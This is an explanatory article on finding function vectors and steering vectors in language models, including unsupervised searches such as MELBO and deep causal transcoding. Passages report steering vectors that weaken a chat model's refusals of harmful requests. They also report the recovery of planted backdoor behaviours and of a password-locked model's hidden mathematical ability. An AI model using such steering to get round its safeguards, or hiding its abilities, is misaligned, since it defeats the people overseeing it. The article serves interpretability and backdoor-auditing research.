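# Finding Function Vectors and Other Task Directions in Language Models Without Labelled Tasks

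## What a function vector is, and where labels enter the search

A function vector is a list of numbers that makes a language model carry out a particular task when added to the model's internal state. For example, GPT-J normally continues the prompt "The word 'limitless', means" with "without limits", but continues it with "finite" when the function vector for antonyms is added. The prompt contains no instructions or examples, and the model has not been retrained. Todd, Li and colleagues introduced the term and the standard method for building these vectors in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They built vectors for more than 40 tasks, including translation, past tenses and capital cities.

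The original recipe for finding function vectors starts with a task that a person has chosen and examples of it with correct answers. Newer methods try to find the same kind of vector without a list of tasks. Whether they succeed depends on whether they remove the need for human knowledge of the tasks or only move it to another step. To judge that, we need to know where the original recipe uses labels.

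### The parts of the model involved

A language model splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which typically have dozens of layers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, which starts as a plain encoding of the token. Each layer reads this vector, computes a result and adds it back to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it.

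Since layers only add to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector too, and later layers will process it along with everything else. The stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning, because rotating the whole space and the weight matrices to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A task could lie along any direction in GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional stream, so a search for tasks can't just check each coordinate.

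Each layer contains a number of attention heads, which work in parallel. A head reads from the residual streams of other tokens and adds a vector to the stream of the present one, so heads are the parts that move information from one place in the prompt to another. The other half of the layer, a small network called a multilayer perceptron, works on one token at a time. For the last token of the prompt, Todd and colleagues write the whole update as

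$$\mathbf{h}_\ell = \mathbf{h}_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_{j} a_{\ell j}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the perceptron and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head $j$.

Models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, early →", a good model answers "late". Attention heads have an obvious role in this, because the answer appears at the last token and the evidence about the task has to be carried there from earlier tokens.

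Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model once on the prompt "Love" and once on the prompt "Hate", subtracted the second set of activations from the first, multiplied the difference by a strength $c$, and added the result to one layer's activations while the model processed other prompts. The model then continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering appeals to researchers because it usually needs less data than retraining and doesn't change the weights.

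Turner and colleagues get their vector by subtraction. Subramani and colleagues had earlier used gradient descent, adjusting a vector step by step until the model produced a target sentence. Either method can produce function vectors, which *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) lists as one case of steering. They are a demanding case because a function vector for antonyms, for example, has to produce an answer that depends on the input word, whereas a wedding vector only has to push every output towards the same topic.

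### Building the antonym vector

In a crude first test, Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts full of antonym pairs and averaged the entire residual stream at the last token after layer 12. They then added this average to the residual stream on prompts that held a single word and no examples. The model produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The average evidently contains information about the task, mixed with much that is unrelated. The full method tries to isolate the task information by identifying the attention heads that add it to the stream.

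It needs data first. Todd and colleagues took antonym pairs from a published dataset and kept the 2,398 in which both words are single tokens. Where a word had several antonyms, they had GPT-4 choose one and checked the choice by hand. Each prompt shows ten pairs and then a query word without its answer. Only prompts on which the model already ranks the right answer first go into the set $P_t$ for task $t$. Over 100 such prompts they average the output of each head at the last token:

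$$\bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p_i^t \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p_i^t)$$

Then they shuffle the answers in the examples. A shuffled prompt $s$ has the same layout and vocabulary, but each example pairs a word with an answer that belongs to some other word. The examples no longer follow the rule, so the model gives the right answer less often.

Next comes the patching. The experimenter runs the model on a shuffled prompt and overwrites the output of one head with that head's average from the correct prompts, leaving all other heads as they are. If the probability of the right answer rises, that head was carrying something about the task. The size of the rise is the causal indirect effect:

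$$\mathrm{CIE}^{\,t}_{\ell j}(s) = f(s;\, \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(s)[y]$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer to the query, $f(s)[y]$ is the probability that the model gives it after the shuffled prompt $s$, and $f(s;\, \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]$ is the same probability when the average replaces the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$. If patching a head raises the probability of the correct answer from 10 to 15 per cent, the head's effect on that prompt is 0.05.

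One prompt proves little, so the score for a head is an average over a set $S_t$ of 25 shuffled prompts for each task and over a whole set of tasks $\mathcal{T}$. This is the average indirect effect, or AIE:

$$\mathrm{AIE}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{25\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}}\;\sum_{s \in S_t} \mathrm{CIE}^{\,t}_{\ell j}(s)$$

For GPT-J, the set $\mathcal{T}$ contained 18 tasks. The highest score of any head was about 0.053, and in the much larger Llama 2 70B it was about 0.037, so no single head restores the task. The strongest heads are mostly in the early and middle layers, and they attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Scores can be positive or negative, and selecting the highest ones keeps heads that raise the probability of the right answer. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) uses paired interventions to test whether each task-sensitive head supports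 the answer or suppresses it.

The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the best heads, the set $\mathcal{A}$:

$$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The heads in $\mathcal{A}$ are the same for every task because the AIE averages over all tasks, but the head outputs in the sum come only from task $t$. For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues used ten heads because accuracy on most tasks levelled off at that number. They then add the vector to the last token's residual stream about a third of the way up the model, giving $\mathbf{h}'_\ell = \mathbf{h}_\ell + v_t$.

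### How well it works

The main test covers six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals. The zero-shot prompts contain a query and no examples, and the shuffled prompts contain ten wrong ones. Average accuracies from Todd and colleagues, in per cent:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads summed | Layer of addition | Zero-shot, without vector | Zero-shot, with vector | Shuffled, without vector | Shuffled, with vector |
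|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 448 | 10 | 9 of 28 | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 2,816 | 50 | 15 of 44 | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 5,120 | 100 | 26 of 80 | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

The average of the whole residual stream worked passably for antonyms at layer 12, but at layer 9 in GPT-J it gave only 9.5 per cent accuracy across the six tasks, so selecting particular heads helps a great deal.

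The test queries are ones that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers, although Todd and colleagues found similar results without this filter. Scores varied widely by task. The antonym vector scored 48.2 per cent, the one for capital cities 83.2 and the one for past tenses 19.7. On 34 further tasks, the zero-shot average was 46.1 per cent in GPT-J and 74.2 in Llama 2 70B. Four GPT-J vectors, including those for synonyms and sentiment, had hardly any effect. How reliably the method works in other models is a separate question.

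Antonyms give an argument that the vector stands for a function and doesn't merely push the output towards a certain kind of word. Suppose the vector worked as a fixed displacement $v$ between word encodings, so that adding it to "big" gave "small". Adding it to "small" would then have to give "big". This means $w + 2v = w$, so $v = 0$, and a word would be its own antonym. A fixed vector that produces antonyms in both directions must therefore rely on later layers to compute the antonym. This fits the finding that vectors added in the late layers have almost no effect, since a plain displacement should work as well there as in earlier layers.

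A third piece of evidence is more mixed. A function vector can be decoded into a distribution over the vocabulary, and Todd and colleagues constructed substitute vectors that decode to the same words. A substitute that matched the top 100 tokens of the antonym vector scored 4.8 per cent. One that matched the entire vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens, scored 39.6, compared with 48.2 for the original vector. For capital cities, the full match scored only 29.0, compared with 83.2 for the original. The decoded vocabulary clearly doesn't explain all of a function vector's effect, but for some tasks it explains a large part.

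Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted to make a vector for another task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". In GPT-J, the resulting vector produced the capital of the last country 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted directly from that task and 32 per cent for a prompt with ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, with 6 per cent accuracy against 16 per cent for the direct vector. So even with one vector for each dataset, it is not obvious that each is a separate function, or that the model has only one representation of each task.

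### A task vector from a single layer

On the day that Todd and colleagues posted their paper, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, which describes a simpler procedure that does not rank heads. Each prompt is a row of examples followed by a query and an arrow, and the task vector is the entire residual stream at the arrow after some layer $L$. They compute the vector with a dummy query such as "Plum" so that it does not depend on the real query. Then they run the model on the real query and the arrow alone, and replace the arrow's state at layer $L$ with the stored vector. On 18 tasks and seven models, this kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning, while prompts with neither examples nor vector had an accuracy of 10 to 20 per cent. For antonyms in LLaMA 13B, accuracy was 74 per cent with the task vector, 80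 with examples and 19 with neither. The vector can also override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed picking the last item of a list but the vector was for picking the first, the model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

Those numbers look much better than the 9.5 per cent that Todd and colleagues report for their layer average, which also comes from the whole residual stream, but the set-ups differ. Hendel and colleagues replace the state and use the layer that scored best on a development set, while Todd and colleagues add to the state and fix the layer in advance. The two papers also don't test the same six tasks.

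### One vector for each dataset

Neither procedure can find a task that nobody has written down. In the recipe of Todd and colleagues, every formula depends on a task $t$, which stands for a dataset. Computing the average outputs requires prompts that show the task, and making the shuffled prompts requires answers to shuffle. The causal effect is the change in the probability of the correct answer $y$, so measuring it requires knowing $y$. The recipe produces one vector per dataset, and getting another vector requires another dataset. Todd and colleagues assembled their datasets from published corpora, Wikipedia and lists generated by ChatGPT, then dropped the tasks on which the model did no better than a constant guess. The number of vectors they found therefore depends on how many tasks they collected and is not an upper limit on what the model can do.

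The head ranking carries over to tasks that were not used to compute it. Todd and colleagues computed the AIE only on tasks where the model must supply something absent from the prompt, but the resulting heads also gave working vectors for tasks such as picking the animal out of a list of objects. Someone who already has the ten heads therefore needs no shuffled prompts or causal scores for a new task, but still needs correct examples of it. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector forms as a linear combination of the demonstrations in the prompt. If so, the vector is made from the labelled examples themselves.

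Later variants keep this starting point. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) ranks heads by AIE but sums their outputs for a single prompt instead of averaging over many. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) applies the recipe to parts of speech, using 1,000 data points from a tagged corpus and shuffling the tags to make the spoiled prompts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) calls the AIE procedure "a supervised search over patching interventions" and ranks heads without it, but its prompts are still few-shot examples of a known task.

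### Prompts, search, selection

That last case shows why it is too coarse to ask whether a method uses labels. Labels can enter at three points.

Labels can enter through the prompts. If someone sorts the text by task, or writes it to bring out one task, the activations already contain knowledge of the task before any search begins. The most obvious example is a prompt that gives the correct answer beside each question. "Love" and "Hate" are also labels, because Turner and colleagues chose the two words knowing which quality they wanted.

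Labels can enter through the search, which is the calculation that produces or scores candidate directions. A search that uses the average indirect effect (AIE) needs labels because the AIE measures how much an attention head raises the probability of the correct answer. A search without labels would use a quantity that can be computed without knowing that answer.

Labels can also enter through selection, when someone uses them to choose among the finished candidates. Hendel and colleagues get one task vector from every layer and keep the one that gives the best answers. A method that produces hundreds of directions offers far more candidates to choose from.

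| Method | Prompts | Search | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd and colleagues | Examples with correct answers, one set per task | Ranks heads by the probability of the right answer | Number of heads and layer, by accuracy on the tasks |
| Hendel and colleagues | Examples with correct answers, one set per task | No labels: reads a vector off each layer | Layer, by accuracy on a development set |
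| Turner and colleagues | Two prompts chosen for their contrast | No labels: subtracts one activation from the other | Layer and strength, by tuning |

Two of these three methods use no labels in the search, but neither would be described as discovering tasks. In machine learning, "unsupervised" usually means that the objective is calculated without target answers, so the word covers only the middle column. A method can be unsupervised in this sense even if all its inputs are arithmetic questions, or if it produces 500 directions and reports only the six that improved a benchmark.

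Labels in the prompts and labels in the selection weaken a claim of discovery in different ways. Labels in the prompts limit which directions the search can find. If the model reads only arithmetic, the search won't find a direction for translation. Ordinary web text also limits the search to some degree, because someone chose it and it contains some tasks often and others almost never. Labels in the selection don't change the set of candidates, but they affect which ones are reported. They also inflate the measured accuracy, because the best of 500 directions on a labelled test will look good partly by luck. Choosing directions on one set of questions and reporting accuracy on another removes that luck. But directions that matched no label still go unreported, and those may be the ones that a search without a task list was meant to find.

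Labels are harmless when used only for measurement. If a researcher fixes the set of directions first, tests all of them on labelled tasks and reports every score, the labels have not affected what the method found.

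## Steering vectors trained to change later layers

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, proposed a search for steering vectors that needs no correct answers. They add a vector to the residual stream at an early layer, the source layer, and adjust it to change the activations at a later layer, the target layer, as much as possible. The experimenter doesn't specify what the vector should make the model do. They hope the vector will switch the model into a behaviour it already has, and that a person can identify the behaviour by reading the output. Later papers call the method MELBO, after the title of the April 2024 post.

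### The objective

The search runs on a set of $n$ prompts, often just one. Let $\theta$ be the steering vector and $R$ its norm. $I_i$ is the set of token positions that count in prompt $i$, and $Z_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the target-layer activation at token $t$ of that prompt when $\theta$ is present, so $Z_{i,t}(0)$ is the ordinary activation. The search looks for

$$\max_{\theta:\ \|\theta\|_2=R}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_{t\in I_i}\left\|Z_{i,t}(\theta)-Z_{i,t}(0)\right\|_2^{\,p}\right)^{1/q}$$

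Training starts from a random vector $\theta$ of length $R$. The experimenter runs the prompt with and without $\theta$, measures the distance between the target-layer activations, and computes the gradient, which gives the change in $\theta$ that would increase this distance fastest. The experimenter discards the part of the gradient that points along $\theta$, since it would only change the vector's length, then takes a step and rescales the result to length $R$. The experimenter adds the same vector at every token and keeps the model's weights fixed. Without the constraint on length, the search could raise the objective by making the vector longer until the output became nonsense.

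A higher exponent $p$ makes the search favor large changes at a few tokens over moderate changes at many. Suppose one vector moves the activations of two tokens by 3 each, and another moves a single token's activations by 4. With $p=2$ the first vector scores higher (18 against 16), but with $p=4$ the second does (256 against 162). Mack and Turner recommend 2 or 4, because larger values mostly gave vectors that did nothing or produced gibberish.

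The exponent $q$ is there to help training get started. Random vectors barely change the later layers, so the differences are tiny at first, and raising them to the fourth power leaves almost no gradient. Setting $q=p$ takes the $p$-th root of the sum, which makes the objective for a single prompt grow in proportion to the differences. The other option, $q=1$, leaves the sum as it is. The suggested defaults are layer 8 for the source and the layer eight from the end for the target, with $R$ between 0.1 and 10.

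The objective has many local maxima, and gradient ascent climbs to one near its starting point. Starting from different random vectors can therefore produce different steering vectors for the same prompt. To avoid finding the same maximum again, Mack and Turner usually train the vectors one at a time and require each to be orthogonal to all the earlier ones.

Orthogonal vectors can have the same effect, because later layers may turn different inputs into similar results. When a reader asked about this, Mack compared two vectors that had similar effects on a model's answers. They were orthogonal at the source layer (cosine similarity 0), but the changes they caused at the target layer had a cosine similarity of 0.52. At the end of the prompt the figure was 0.87, and the average over all pairs of vectors was 0.25. Mack suggested penalising similar changes at the target layer instead. The number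 of orthogonal vectors is therefore a poor guide to the number of behaviours. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, which started from a vector found by this method, gives an extreme example.

A fixed vector gives every token the same push, and some behaviours might need a different push at different tokens. For these, Mack and Turner train a LoRA adapter, a small change to a weight matrix built from two thin matrices. They apply it to the output weights $W$ of the source layer's perceptron:

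$$W' = W + R\,\Omega_B\,\Omega_A^{\top}$$

The objective is the same, and each column of $\Omega_A$ and $\Omega_B$ has length 1. If each matrix has one column, the adapter adds a vector in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the perceptron's hidden activations at each token. With more columns, the direction can also vary from token to token.

### Why a large effect might mean something

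The objective does not refer to meaning, and Mack and Turner worried that the method would find nothing. A small $R$ might have no effect, and a large one might only break the model. For most of the prompts they tried, however, an intermediate value changed the substance of the output but kept it fluent.

They explain this by the way trained networks damp noise. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly orthogonal to any direction chosen in advance. In GPT-J's 4,096-dimensional stream, for example, a random vector typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along such a direction. If the later layers respond strongly to certain directions and weakly to the rest, random vectors will hardly affect them. A vector of the same length that has a large effect must therefore lie substantially along the directions to which those layers respond strongly. Mack and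 Turner offer this as a principle for finding important directions from very little text. They contrast it with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn a dictionary of directions from a very large sample of activations.

The first step of the argument is that a direction with a large effect on later layers matters to the computation in those layers, which is true almost by definition. The second step, that the effect is a behaviour a person would recognise, is much less certain, because a vector that turns the output into gibberish also has a large effect. Whether the second step holds depends on what happens at moderate norms.

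The simplest check is to compare the trained vectors with random ones. Mack and Turner found that, at the norm where trained vectors gave interesting results, random vectors mostly just reworded the usual answer, if they changed it at all. Comparing the two at the same norm is somewhat unfair, since random vectors haven't been trained to have an effect, so one reader suggested that random vectors with a larger norm might do just as well. The post replies that random vectors seem to have no useful norm at all, but it presents this as a subjective impression from experiments and gives no counts.

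*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) has since measured the damping. It gradually moved the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another and recorded the model's output. The output hardly changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. Networks with random weights showed no such regions, and the boundaries became sharper during training. Dissimilar prompts fell into different regions. This supports the second step of the argument, because it suggests that a push large enough to leave a region tends to produce activations with a different meaning. But the experiment only tested points between the activations of real prompts, and a trained vector can move activations anywhere.

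Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested vectors made with Mack and Turner's objective directly. If a network damps everything except certain special directions, then a push along one of those directions should have more effect than an equally large push split between two of them. They rotated activations at an early layer, layer 2 by default, towards a chosen direction and found the angle at which the second-to-last layer's response crossed a threshold. Then they repeated this for mixtures of two directions and fitted the curve

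$$x_1^{\,k}+x_2^{\,k}=1$$

Here $x_1$ is the size of the push along the first direction, as a fraction of the push that direction would need to cross the threshold alone, and $x_2$ is the same for the second. The exponent $k$ is unrelated to $p$ in the search objective. If $k$ is 2, neither direction is special compared with mixtures of the two. If $k$ is above 2, mixtures must be larger to reach the threshold.

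For directions computed from contrasting pairs of prompts, such as sentences about "he" and "she", $k$ was about 2.3. It was smaller but still above 2 for the vectors trained to change later layers, and about 2 for random directions. These differences are modest. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be only about 5 per cent larger to have the same effect. The result for the trained vectors is also partly due to how they are made. Training moves each one to a local peak of downstream effect, so nearby mixtures should have less effect. The result for contrasting prompts is stronger evidence for special directions, because those directions are computed without using the later layers.

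The damping also bears on whether gradient ascent is necessary. For a very short vector, the change at the target layer is approximately $J_{i,t}\,\theta$, where $J_{i,t}$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives that relates small changes in $\theta$ to changes in the target activation. With $p=2$ and $q=1$ the objective then becomes

$$\sum_{i,t}\|J_{i,t}\,\theta\|_2^2=\theta^{\top}\Big(\sum_{i,t}J_{i,t}^{\top}J_{i,t}\Big)\theta$$

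The best direction is now the top eigenvector of the matrix in brackets, which standard linear algebra can find without random restarts. A reader asked whether this kind of approach would work. Mack had not tried the Jacobian but had tried the first few eigenvectors of the objective's second derivatives at $\theta=0$, on one prompt in a small model, and these had no interesting effect at any norm. At $\theta=0$, the matrix of second derivatives is exactly twice the matrix in brackets, so this was in effect the same test. One failure on one prompt is weak evidence, but it is what one would expect if small pushes stay inside a stable region and the interesting behaviour begins at its edge.

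### What the vectors did

The experiments used base and chat versions of Qwen, a family of open models. Base models are trained only to continue text, and chat models are then trained further to answer users.

| Model | Vectors trained | Training prompt | Notable vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B-Chat | 32 | One request | 4 chosen for study |
| Qwen-1.8B-Base | 32 | One arithmetic prompt | 7 made the model show its working |
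| Qwen-1.8B-Base with planted behaviours | 100 | One arithmetic prompt | 3 for one behaviour, 2 for the other |
| Qwen-1.8B-Chat with planted behaviours | 100 | One arithmetic prompt | 2 for one behaviour, 1 for the other |

Most of the 32 vectors for Qwen-14B-Chat only reworded the model's usual answer. Of the four that Mack and Turner studied, two weakened the model's refusals of harmful requests, including in longer conversations. The other two made the model treat the question as part of a game, Minecraft in one case and Dungeons & Dragons in the other.

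The game vectors were also tested on a few questions that could be about a game or real life, to see whether they had any effect beyond the training prompt. When asked how to mine for diamonds, the ordinary model described industrial excavators, while the model with the Minecraft vector recommended a pickaxe. The steered model answered every ambiguous question as if it were about the relevant game. But the Minecraft vector also introduced an error. The steered model advised taming a wolf with raw fish, which doesn't work in the game, whereas the unsteered model correctly recommended bones when asked about Minecraft by name.

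These vectors resemble the wedding vector of Turner and colleagues more than a function vector, since they change what the model talks about. The arithmetic experiment is closer to a task. Its training prompt starts with an example in which $a=6+2$, $b=3+7$ and $a \times b$ is given as 80 with no working. The same question follows with $a=5+6$ and $b=2+7$. Qwen-1.8B-Base normally follows the example and answers at once, and it was right only 11 per cent of the time on instances with different numbers.

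One of the seven vectors that made the model reason in steps raised accuracy to 63 per cent on instances it had not been trained on. On the training prompt, the steered model first repeated the wrong answer, 80, then worked through the sums and arrived at 99. On a test instance, it put the whole calculation on one line. So the vector changed how the model answered, using arithmetic the model could already do, rather than storing a particular piece of text.

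The 63 per cent is the accuracy of a single vector, and the post gives no figures for the other six. The scoring was also lenient, since a completion counted as correct if the right product appeared in any of three set phrases, even after a wrong answer. That makes sense for testing whether the model can reach the right answer, but the figure is not the accuracy of its first answer. Mack and Turner also knew about step-by-step reasoning beforehand and set up the example to see whether the search would find it. Even so, the objective didn't reward showing working or getting correct answers, and someone who had never heard of the technique could have noticed it in 7 of the 32 outputs.

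An adapter trained on a version of the problem without the worked example made the same model answer in Portuguese. The model consistently did this for other numbers too, but it got the mathematics wrong in a different way each time. For $a=8+2$ and $b=9+1$ it added 8 and 9 and gave 17, and for another pair it gave −24. Mack and Turner concluded that their adapters generalised less coherently than their vectors, and attributed this to the adapters' greater flexibility.

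### Looking for planted behaviours

In all of these experiments, a person looked at the output and decided what was interesting. To have a known target, Mack and Turner planted backdoors, behaviours that a model shows only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. They trained Qwen-1.8B-Base and Qwen-1.8B-Chat to solve the arithmetic problem step by step, but to declare a love of cheese if the first sum was $0+0$ and to repeat "I HATE YOU" if it was $0+1$. Then they trained 100 orthogonal vectors on one problem that contained neither trigger.

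In the base model, three vectors brought out the hatred and two brought out the cheese. In the chat model, two brought out the hatred and one brought out the cheese. Most of the other vectors gave noisy versions of the normal working, sometimes mixed with another subject, such as street directions or a detective's list of suspects. One vector for the base model produced "The product is great! I love this product!", which looks like a partial version of the cheese response.

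This is better evidence for label-free search than the game vectors are, because the behaviours were really in the model and the training prompt gave no hint of them. But the target did influence the experiment through the settings, which were tuned by hand by people who knew what they had planted and could tell when the settings were good enough. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour would have no such signal. With a yield of one to three in a hundred, they would also have to read a lot of output, although a model that suddenly praises cheese is easy to notice.

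The method failed to find a subtler backdoor. When the first sum was $4+2$, the model was supposed to multiply the numbers in both sums instead of adding them, so that it wrote $4+2=8$. On all other problems it was supposed to reason correctly. Mack and Turner tried various settings for vectors and adapters in both models, without success. A likely reason is that the objective favours large changes, and multiplying instead of adding may alter the later layers far less than abandoning arithmetic.

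This failure matters more for function vectors than the success with cheese, because swapping addition for multiplication changes which function the model applies while leaving the subject and format alone. An antonym vector differs from a synonym vector in the same way. None of the experiments included a search for such vectors on ordinary word tasks.

### Unnatural activations and sensitive settings

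Several readers objected that the vectors can push activations to values that no real text would produce. The results may then show what the network can be made to do, but little about how it normally works. One reader compared this to explaining a computer program's output by pointing to code that could run if someone tampered with the memory, rather than the code that actually ran. Readers proposed keeping the steered activations within the range seen on real text, or checking whether any real prompt produces a similar activation, but no one in the discussion reported trying either.

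One reply accepted that somebody should measure how natural the behaviours are. Optimisation can force even a network with random weights to output a chosen fact, so eliciting an output doesn't prove that the model already contained it. But this objective doesn't target any particular output, so the search is less likely to create the behaviours it finds. The search also recovered backdoors that training had put in the model, which is further evidence that it can find existing behaviours.

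Mack and Turner want to find out what a model might do in unusual situations, so a direction that ordinary text never uses can still be worth knowing about. The objection is more serious for anyone who wants to list the functions a model uses in normal operation, because an effective vector may not correspond to any of them.

The other main complaint was that the results depend on a norm chosen by hand. In reply, Mack suggested training a few vectors at each of several norms and measuring how varied the outputs were. The useful norm might be where variety begins to rise steeply. Alternatives were to train a language model to pick the norm, or to use many norms and have a trusted model flag odd results.

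*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student project, tried a version of the first idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a smaller model from another family. The students trained 128 vectors and got the most interesting results at a norm of about 0.7. The outputs began to lose coherence above 0.55, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, and were mostly nonsense beyond about 0.9. The useful range was therefore narrow even within one model, although Mack and Turner recommend searching from 0.1 to 10. The students' measure of variety also peaked near 0.7, but the peak is hard to interpret because they define the measure as the average similarity of the outputs, which should fall as variety grows.

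Three vectors in the replication made the model answer in Vietnamese, German or Chinese, and two made it respond like a crisis helpline, even to a question about the nearest airport. The students found no Minecraft vector and didn't attempt the backdoor test. The method therefore carries over to another model, but it can find different behaviours there. Results can also vary within a single model. Mack and Turner discovered that they had used a non-standard chat format for Qwen-14B-Chat, and in a preliminary rerun with the right format, the Minecraft behaviour appeared again but came from a different vector in the set.

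Mack's later work, which connects the objective to tensor decomposition, replaced training vectors one at a time with a much more efficient algorithm and a rule of thumb for choosing the norm. Mack reports testing it on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained to hide its mathematical ability unless the prompt contained a password. Without the password, a single vector raised the model's score on mathematics problems from 3 to 23 per cent. With ten or more prompts, the new algorithm tends to find many vectors for whatever concept is most prominent in the prompts. For example, harmful requests give vectors that weaken refusals, and problems that a password-locked model has been trained not to solve give vectors that restore the ability. The search still uses no labels, but choosing ten prompts of one kind already largely specifies the task.

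## Fitting a small network to many layers at once

Mack and Turner's first search scores a steering vector by how much it changes the target layer's activations, regardless of direction. A vector that triggers two behaviours at once can produce a larger change than a vector for either one alone, so the search may return a mixture. Their next method, deep causal transcoding (December 2024), also models the direction of the change. It fits a small network to the whole computation between the source layer and the target layer, then uses that network's input weights as steering vectors. The fitting uses only the model's own activations and gradients, so it needs no labels.

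### One term for each circuit

Mack assumes that many behaviours depend on circuits that span only a few layers. For refusal, one layer might add a direction that means "this request is harmful", and a later layer might respond by adding a direction that leads to a refusal. If both steps happen between the source and target layers, adding the first direction at the source should make the second appear at the target. Mack uses a stretch of about ten layers, which is long enough to contain many such circuits. It also gives the effects of unimportant directions more layers in which to die out.

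Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the change in the target layer's activations when the experimenter adds $\theta$ at the source layer, averaged over token positions and prompts. The small network approximates it as

$$\hat\Delta(\theta)=\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\alpha_\ell\,\sigma\big(\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle\big)\,u_\ell$$

Each term has an input direction $v_\ell$ and an output direction $u_\ell$, both of length 1, and a strength $\alpha_\ell\ge 0$. The inner product $\langle v_\ell,\theta\rangle$ measures how far $\theta$ points along $v_\ell$, and the activation function $\sigma$ transforms that number. In the refusal example, $v_\ell$ would be the "harmful" direction and $u_\ell$ the "refuse" direction.

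The obvious way to fit this network is to add random vectors, record what happens and adjust the parameters. Mack expected that to take far too many samples, because random vectors would barely activate any term. The method matches derivatives instead:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k!}\left\|R^k\,T^{(k)}-\hat T^{(k)}\right\|^2$$

Here $T^{(k)}$ contains all the $k$-th derivatives of $\Delta$ at $\theta=0$, and $\hat T^{(k)}$ contains those of the small network. $T^{(1)}$ is the Jacobian, and $T^{(2)}$ is a three-dimensional array with one index for the output coordinate and two for the inputs. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries, and $R$ is the norm of the steering vectors. A larger $R$ gives more weight to the higher derivatives. Each of Mack's three choices of $\sigma$ reduces the infinite sum to a form that is practical to compute.

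### Why the Jacobian can mix two directions

The simplest choice is $\sigma(x)=x$. The small network's second and higher derivatives are then always zero, so fitting it means approximating the Jacobian by a sum of terms $\alpha_\ell u_\ell v_\ell^{\top}$. The singular value decomposition does this. Its first input direction is the unit vector with the largest linear effect, as *An exploration of the J lens* explains for a layer's effect on the model's final outputs. Each later direction has the largest effect among unit vectors orthogonal to the earlier ones.

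These are the true directions only if the true directions are themselves orthogonal. Suppose that the layers contain two circuits of strength 1, with input directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ that are 60 degrees apart and output directions $u_1$ and $u_2$ that are orthogonal. With the horizontal axis halfway between the inputs, $v_1=(0.87,\,0.5)$ and $v_2=(0.87,\,-0.5)$. The Jacobian is $J=u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}$, and

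$$J^{\top}J=v_1v_1^{\top}+v_2v_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The input directions from the decomposition are the eigenvectors of this matrix, which are the two axes. One is the bisector of $v_1$ and $v_2$, 30 degrees from each, and the other is perpendicular to it, so the decomposition finds neither true direction. Steering along the bisector activates both circuits at 87 per cent of full strength. Steering along the perpendicular activates one at half strength and pushes the other backwards by the same amount.

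Computing the Jacobian more accurately wouldn't help. Write $b$ for the bisector, $c$ for its perpendicular, $p$ for the unit vector along $u_1+u_2$ and $q$ for the one along $u_1-u_2$. Then

$$u_1v_1^{\top}+u_2v_2^{\top}=1.22\,p\,b^{\top}+0.71\,q\,c^{\top}$$

up to rounding. Both sides are the same matrix, so first derivatives cannot distinguish a model with the circuits $v_1\to u_1$ and $v_2\to u_2$ from one with the circuits $b\to p$ and $c\to q$. This is a failure of identifiability, which means that the observations fit several answers equally well. Orthogonal inputs aren't always enough either. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ were 90 degrees apart and equally strong, $J^{\top}J$ would be the identity matrix in their plane, and any perpendicular pair would do.

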